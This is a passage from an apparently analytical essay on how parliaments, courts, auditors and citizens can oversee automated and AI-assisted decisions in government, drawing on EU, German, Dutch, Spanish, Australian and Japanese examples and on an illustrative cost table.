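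Trust in government and its legitimacy often diverge. A voter whose party has just lost may expect nothing good from the new government and still accept its right to govern. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) finds that trust is most strongly associated with partisanship and with whether people feel they have political influence, so a change of government can alter trust without making the system any more or less democratic. Some distrust is useful because it leads people to check what the government does. Conversely, a pensioner may trust a system completely because it has always paid her, although neither she nor her member of parliament can change it.

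Abiri defines legitimacy as the widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that it is exercised rightfully. Social media companies are Abiri's main example of good performance without that belief. They gave far more people the chance to speak and organize, but the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for online speech. Government agencies have a clearer source of authority because a parliament can pass laws that bind them. But if a supplier's default setting determines whom an agency investigates, the public can again ask why a company should make that choice.

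Public belief that a government is legitimate isn't enough to make it so, because people may hold that belief only because they don't know about choices such as a hidden threshold for flagging fraud. A survey could test this by telling a random half of respondents who set the threshold, how many honest people it flags and who can change it. If support were much lower in that half, the other half's satisfaction would be weak evidence that the system is legitimate.

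Supporters of performance-based legitimacy are right that democratic decisions have to be carried out. People who vote for a care allowance haven't got what they voted for if the office takes a year to pay it. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Schmitz and Bryson argue that public agencies are legitimate only to the extent that the public can trust them to work toward the goals set by its elected representatives. On this view, a reliable agency pleases its users and also makes their votes count. That is a better argument for AI in government than the hope that issuing passports faster will make people trust ministers.

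As critics point out, an agency can carry out a bad decision as efficiently as a good one. Schmitz and Bryson themselves warn that AI could weaken a bureaucracy's ability to resist extreme policies, even when a legitimate government adopts them. In the Dutch childcare scandal, an agency did serious harm while parliament and the courts supported its decisions.

Even a government that cares only about its ratings has reason to listen to this criticism, based on the OECD's figures. Only 31% of people feel that the political system lets people like them have a say in what the government does. People who think they could voice their opinion on decisions affecting their community are about six percentage points more likely to trust their local government, a larger difference than the 4.1 points for satisfaction with administrative services. Both figures are correlations, and people who trust their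 council may be more inclined to think it listens. But the figures don't support the idea that faster service could make up for having no say.

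## How parliaments, courts and citizens can keep control

People have a say over automated decisions only if somebody acting for them can stop or change the software. Parliament can set limits before an agency starts using it, auditors and legislators can check it while it runs, and courts can correct it afterward. The later a mistake is corrected, the more people it can harm. By the time Australia backed down over Robodebt, its automated welfare debt scheme, it had billed some 433,000 people.

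### Before the program decides

German law specifies which decisions a program may make alone. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a fully automatic decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Tax law and social benefits law have their own versions of this rule. A tax office may assess a return automatically unless there is a reason for an official to look at it, and the taxpayer can provide one by writing in a free-text field. A benefits office that automates decisions must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the program would have missed.

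The office could therefore use software to decide the retired woman's top-up, but an official should decide on the one-off cost that the office "may" cover. The rule for benefits doesn't mention discretion, but an official arguably always has reason to step in when a decision depends on weighing one person's circumstances.

This control takes almost no staff time to apply, and it doesn't seem to hold automation back. German law already allows tax offices to assess most returns automatically, yet they did so for only 16.7% in 2024. The rule is weaker against AI assistants. If software drafts a discretionary refusal and an official signs it after ten seconds, the decision doesn't formally count as fully automatic. Other countries are still working out their rules; Japan's interior ministry, for example, said in September 2026 that it was reviewing the country's general administrative law with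 AI in mind.

In an impact assessment, officials examine what could go wrong with a particular system. Canadian federal departments must complete one and publish the result before they use an automated decision system. The department's answers to a questionnaire place the system on one of four impact levels, and at the upper two a human must make the final decision. Publication matters because the department answering the questions wants the system, so it has a reason to rate the risks as low.

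The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) found that only 14 of 36 member countries required such a risk assessment before using AI in government. (Germany and the United States didn't take part, and the data cover 2023 and 2024.) There is also little evidence that questionnaires prevent harm. Testing has a better record, since it stopped Japan's faulty tool for child-abuse cases before it was used on real families.

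### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns several of these checks into legal duties. It classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The supplier must then manage the system's risks, check the training data, document how the system works, and build in logging and a way for people to oversee it.

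The agency also has to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, register that use in an EU database, tell claimants about it, keep the logs for at least six months, and assign competent people to oversee the system. Those people should be aware of automation bias, but that won't help much if they have only 36 seconds per case.

Benefit agencies don't have to do any of this yet. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For systems already on the market by then, public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. A ban on certain kinds of social scoring has applied since February 2025.

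The act also leaves out much of the software that benefit offices use. Its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so Trelleborg's program and Robodebt would probably fall outside it. The act is more likely to cover fraud models. It exempts some tasks that prepare an official's decision, and a supplier might argue that a model that only flags claims is doing such a task, but the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile individuals.

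The EU's AI Act regulates tax authorities more lightly than benefits agencies. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include choosing whom to audit, and under its preamble, systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities shouldn't count as high-risk law enforcement systems. In the Netherlands, where the tax authority also paid the childcare allowance, a model that helped it reclaim the allowance would be high-risk, while a similar model that picked income tax returns for audit would not. The distinction makes some sense, because an audit rarely stops the money a family lives on, but the same data errors and unequal flagging can occur in both models.

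### Checking a system while it runs

The case for public registers of algorithms is that people can't question a system they have never heard of. Of the 36 countries in the OECD survey, six had a public register, five had only a transparency law or standard, and 25 had neither.

The Dutch register lists more than 1,300 algorithms, and the British register lists 131. The difference probably reflects reporting habits more than the number of systems in use. Britain made its standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025. A mandatory register can evidently stay nearly empty for a year if departments face no consequences for ignoring it.

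Even a full register may not help the retired woman if its entries give only a system's purpose and a contact address. She still wouldn't know how many honest people the system flags, where the threshold is, who can change that threshold, or when it was last changed. An analyst could add these details in a day if the agency knows them, and if it doesn't, that is useful to find out.

Agencies object that such details would help people cheat. German tax law addresses this fairly well. Tax offices may not publish details of their risk filters if that would endanger even-handed taxation. But officials must fully check a sufficient number of randomly chosen returns and be able to select any other return for checking themselves. The authorities must also regularly review whether the filter works. A member of parliament could ask for the error rate in the random sample without learning what triggers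 the filter.

Random sampling is also the least laborious way to audit automated decisions. Suppose auditors spend 500 hours rechecking 1,000 random decisions, at 30 minutes each, and find 20 mistakes. The true error rate is then probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. The sample gives roughly this precision whether the agency makes 20,000 decisions a year or 20 million, so auditing a national agency takes little work for its size. If a town only has the staff to check 100 decisions and finds two mistakes, its error rate is probably between 0.2% and 7%.

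Only 11 of the 36 countries audited AI systems after introducing them. Thirty had a regulator or an ethics board for AI, but these mostly wrote guidance. The OECD also warns of "audit washing", in which a badly designed audit creates false confidence. One example would be an audit that reviews the system's documentation but no case files.

Auditors can use AI themselves. Brazil's Alice system examined nearly 191,000 public purchases in 2023 and triggered 203 audits of contracts worth €4.15 billion. It also cut the time to process an audit from 400 days to eight, according to the OECD. But in the survey, only 12 of the 36 countries used AI for oversight, while 31 used it for the internal processes that oversight is meant to check.

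Auditors can use logs to reconstruct a decision if the logs have been kept. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for benefit decisions. Under Robodebt, the government asked people about earnings from years before. An agency that can reclaim money for five years should keep its logs for at least that long. Keeping logs longer takes more storage and raises privacy concerns, but requires hardly any staff time.

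Parliament could also vote to cap the number of honest people flagged for each cheat caught. None of the parliaments discussed so far has voted on a fraud threshold. A vote on a raw risk score, such as 0.7, would mean little because the score's meaning changes whenever the supplier updates the model, but a cap would still apply after an update. In the earlier example with 100,000 claimants, the lower threshold flagged 4,900 honest people and 1,600 cheats, or about three to one, and the higher threshold about 1.6 to one. A cap of two to one would rule out the lower threshold.

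If the Dutch parliament had voted on the threshold, it might still have chosen the harsher one, because many members wanted a tougher line on fraud in 2013. But voters would have known whom to hold responsible.

### Ministers' answers drafted by Gennai

Parliaments exercise much of their control by questioning ministers, and in Japan AI now helps write the answers. Members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, submit their questions in advance, and officials draft the replies, often overnight. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Helps Draft Diet Answers* (2026) reports on a government survey of budget committee days between late February and early April 2026. On average, officials could start on the last answer at 6:28 p.m. and finished all of them at 1:27 a.m.

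Japan's digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, told an upper house committee in April 2026 that the government would use AI to help draft parliamentary responses because it was short of staff (Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses*). On May 27, when the government-wide pilot of the AI tool Gennai was just starting, he told the full upper house that Gennai had drafted the answer he was giving.

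Mizuho Umemura of the Sanseito party asked how much AI had contributed to that day's answers and warned against formulaic language. Matsumoto replied that he couldn't quantify AI's share. He said staff had drafted the answers with Gennai and checked the facts, and that he had reviewed and approved the result. He argued that faster drafting would leave staff more time for checking and so make answers less formulaic, according to Digital Today.

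Matsumoto has a point, because ministers have always read out answers that somebody else wrote. They are accountable because they have to stand by the answer and face the next question. But an official who has to explain a policy in writing may notice that the explanation doesn't work. That benefit of drafting is easily lost, because an official who checks a draft against past answers will mainly notice whether it matches them.

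On October 30 the Digital Agency began a trial of a more specialized application. It breaks down a member's question and suggests what officials should clarify with the member. It then searches documents officials have uploaded, drafts one or more answers, predicts follow-up questions and looks for contradictions with earlier answers. Officials still coordinate the text with other ministries and approve it. The agency requires them to check every draft against the sources and make all policy judgments themselves.

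Officials can set the level of detail for a given minister or committee, and they can add finished answers to the library the application uses to draft new ones. An evasive answer could then become the model for later answers on the same subject. Contradictions are also one of the few tools opposition members have to force a minister to explain a change of policy. Removing accidental contradictions is useful, but parliament's work would be harder if the application helped officials word a real change so that it looks consistent.

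Nobody has yet published evidence on the quality of the answers. The agency recruited 102 experienced officials from 16 ministries as evaluators, and about 80% of those who answered a survey wanted to use the application. Apolitical, a network for public servants, likewise says the evidence on Gennai covers uptake and user ratings, not measured gains. The agency plans a full launch for the session that starts in January 2027.

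A useful evaluation would compare finishing times, count later corrections, and ask members from several parties to rate answers without knowing which ones AI drafted. The application can only shorten the seven hours or so after the last question arrives. Even without AI, officials could go home earlier if members sent their questions sooner.

Japan has at least been open about using AI in parliamentary answers. When a British member of parliament asked whether the technology department had used AI to help draft legislation or policy, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) replied in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* that officials use approved tools such as Copilot across their work and that ministers had not used AI to draft legislation. But the question was about the department, where officials do most of the drafting. Another member asked how the government ensures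 that AI-drafted advice to ministers is accurate. In *Ministers*, Ian Murray (2026) cited official guidance and a self-assessment, which parliament can't use to check any particular piece of advice.

### If only the government has AI

Some government tools are designed to help officials anticipate how parliament will react. Britain's Parlex searches what members have said in debates, questions and committees, and it helps officials prepare ministers and adjust policies before they reach parliament. This could make policy more responsive to members' concerns, but a minister may also arrive knowing every argument a backbencher has made on pensions in the last ten years.

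Backbenchers can use AI too. In a September 2026 column, the political analyst Masatoshi Honda wrote that some Diet members have AI write their entire speeches and parliamentary questions. A veteran member complained that AI had become the legislator and the legislator its secretary. If AI drafts both the question and the answer, the exchange may still put useful facts on the record, but it no longer shows that either politician understands them.

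The government's main advantage over parliament is its information, not its access to good models. A member of parliament can rent a good model for the price of a few lunches, but no subscription includes the government's unpublished files, prepared answers, case data and system logs. Parliament would therefore gain more from the right to run test cases through a benefits agency's software than from a better chatbot.

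In July 2026 a cross-party study group on AI and democracy proposed giving Diet members and parliamentary staff access to Gennai, or building a separate system for the legislature. Parliamentary staff would use AI to summarize documents, check the wording of bills and prepare background papers, with human checks and logs. The group presented its proposal to the heads of both chambers, who said their steering committees would discuss it, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Lawmakers Propose AI Use for Diet Reform* (2026).

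Sharing Gennai would be cheaper, but an opposition member preparing to question the Digital Agency would type those questions into the agency's own system. A rule against reading the logs might be enough if members trusted it. A separate system avoids the problem and is probably worth the extra money.

Legislators can also use AI to test what the government tells them. Takahiro Anno, who leads the opposition party Team Mirai and co-chairs the study group, recently criticized Govbot, a government chatbot that cost about ¥540 million. Govbot matches keywords to prepared answers, some of them out of date. TV Asahi News's *Government Consultation System Costing 540 Million Yen* (2026) reports that Anno used AI to build an alternative in about an hour during a live stream. The two costs aren't comparable, because a government service has to be secure and maintained for years. But few legislators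 could previously have challenged a software budget by building a rival product, and the agency now has to justify the rest of the spending.

Italy's parliament is further along. In 2025 its Chamber of Deputies presented several generative AI tools, including one that helps members write amendments. Such tools could be used to obstruct legislation. In 2015 the senator Roberto Calderoli used software to produce more than 80 million amendments to a constitutional reform. The Senate's president threw out most of them, but language models could write amendments that are much harder to dismiss. A parliament that gives its members such tools will need to limit how many amendments they can file, and those limits may hurt small parties most.

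Public consultations have a similar problem, since AI can write thousands of different comments for one campaign. AI also helps governments read the responses. Britain's Consult tool sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and the government reported in 2025 that its results were nearly identical to those of officials. The government estimated that the tool could save 75,000 days of work a year across about 500 consultations.

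Software that sorts consultation responses by theme works well for common arguments but may miss a point that only one person raises, such as a carer's observation that a proposed rule would cut off people in hospital. Officials should therefore read every response the software can't place, along with a random sample of the rest. They should also ignore how often an argument appears, since a consultation isn't a vote and AI has made it easy to submit the same argument many times.

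### Reasons, appeals and courts

A person needs to know why a decision went against her. EU data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. They are allowed only if the person consents, a contract requires them, or a law with suitable safeguards permits them. Agencies could argue that this restriction doesn't apply because a risk score was only preparation and an official made the actual decision.

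The EU Court of Justice weakened that argument in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The judges ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise, they reasoned, the applicant couldn't get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

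The same reasoning would apply to a benefits office that buys a score from a supplier. The court set no percentage threshold for "drawing strongly" on a score, but an agency can check its own logs to see how often staff follow the software. An office where they follow it 99.9% of the time would have trouble showing that its staff decide anything.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation has to contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The judges held that the customer was entitled to understand how the check had actually used their personal data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information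 to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

This kind of explanation takes very little staff time. If an agency uses a program to refuse the retired woman's supplement, it can automatically rerun her case with one fact changed and tell her that she would have received the supplement if only one adult had been registered at her address. She then knows that she has to prove her son moved out. If the program is a language model, the agency should rerun the case rather than ask the model for its reasons, because the answer may be plausible but false.

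Courts can also strike down the law behind a system. In February 2020, the district court in The Hague did this with SyRI, a Dutch system that linked data from many agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Parliament had authorized SyRI, and the court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but it found that the law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government hadn't disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people affected could check them. Because the government had used SyRI in poor neighborhoods, the court saw a risk of discrimination that nobody could rule out.

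The government lost largely because it kept secret how SyRI worked and so couldn't show that the system was fair. The judges didn't find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended. The ruling didn't help the parents in the childcare scandal, which involved a different system.

Spain's Supreme Court went further on access to code. Civio, a Spanish foundation, had evidence that the BOSCO program wrongly refused some people a discount on their electricity bills, and in 2018 it asked for the source code. The government refused, citing copyright and security, and two lower courts agreed. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access. It reasoned that when a program applies the law to citizens, they must be able to check that it does so correctly. It also held that the government's copyright doesn't automatically outweigh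 that interest, and that a program's security shouldn't depend on keeping its code secret.

The case took seven years. A program that wrongly refuses 200 people a month would refuse about 16,800 in that time, and most of them would never sue. Access to the code doesn't guarantee understanding either. Trelleborg's system, for example, has 136,000 lines of rules. Somebody with the skills and time has to read the code, and in Spain that was a foundation with a handful of staff.

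A human appeal is faster, but it takes up officials' time, and some German social courts are already struggling with a surge in cases. Agencies could use each appeal to find others affected by the same error. Suppose the woman proves that her son moved out two years ago and the office restores her supplement. It could then search for everyone else it refused because of an old registration and write to them before they object. Abiri similarly proposes that a review should be able to correct the rule as well as the individual result. Only eight of the 36 countries in the OECD survey had a feedback or complaint mechanism for AI in government, so most lack an organized way to learn from such cases.

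The agency should also keep paying her while her objection is pending, at least if it is cutting an existing benefit. This costs money when her objection fails, but it gives the agency a reason to shorten its own delays, because it pays for them.

Compensation comes last and does the least to prevent harm. Australia's additional A$475 million in compensation would come to about A$1,100 per person if divided equally among everyone who received a Robodebt notice, while the average notice was for about A$4,100. Taxpayers fund the compensation, so it affects the people who designed the scheme only if a minister or a court holds them responsible.

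### Do the controls use up the savings?

The most serious objection to all this is practical. Every assessment, audit and appeal takes up staff time that automation was supposed to save. How much they need depends on the size of the office. Suppose automation saves 20 minutes per decision, and compare a national agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year with a town that makes 500. The figures are invented:

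| Hours in the first year | National agency | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by automation | 33,333 | 167 |
| Impact assessment | 300 | 300 |
| Register entry | 10 | 10 |
| Random audit, 30 minutes per case | 500 (1,000 cases) | 50 (100 cases) |
| Appeals, 2% of decisions at one hour each | 2,000 | 10 |
| Total for these controls | 2,810 | 370 |

The controls take about 8% of what the agency saved, but more than twice what the town saved. Having an official check every decision for ten minutes would take half of the savings in both places. For the agency, that is six times as much as all the other controls take, and hurried checks may catch fewer errors than a careful audit of 1,000 cases.

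National agencies therefore have time for assessments, audits and appeals, and they should reserve individual checks for decisions that could do serious harm, such as stopping a payment or removing a child. The objection is much stronger for towns, but a hundred towns that use the same software can share one assessment and one register entry. Each town then spends about three hours on them instead of 310, and its total falls to 63 hours, or 38% of the time it saves. A pooled audit would also be more accurate, because 100 cases from each town make a sample of 10,000.

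Sharing works only if somebody organizes it, such as a prefecture, an audit office or an association of towns, ideally before the towns sign the purchase contract. The Netherlands, by contrast, is cutting advisory bodies and policy evaluations while it expands AI. Even the 8% from the table, applied to the €3.5 billion a year that the Dutch government hopes to save, would provide €280 million a year for checking.
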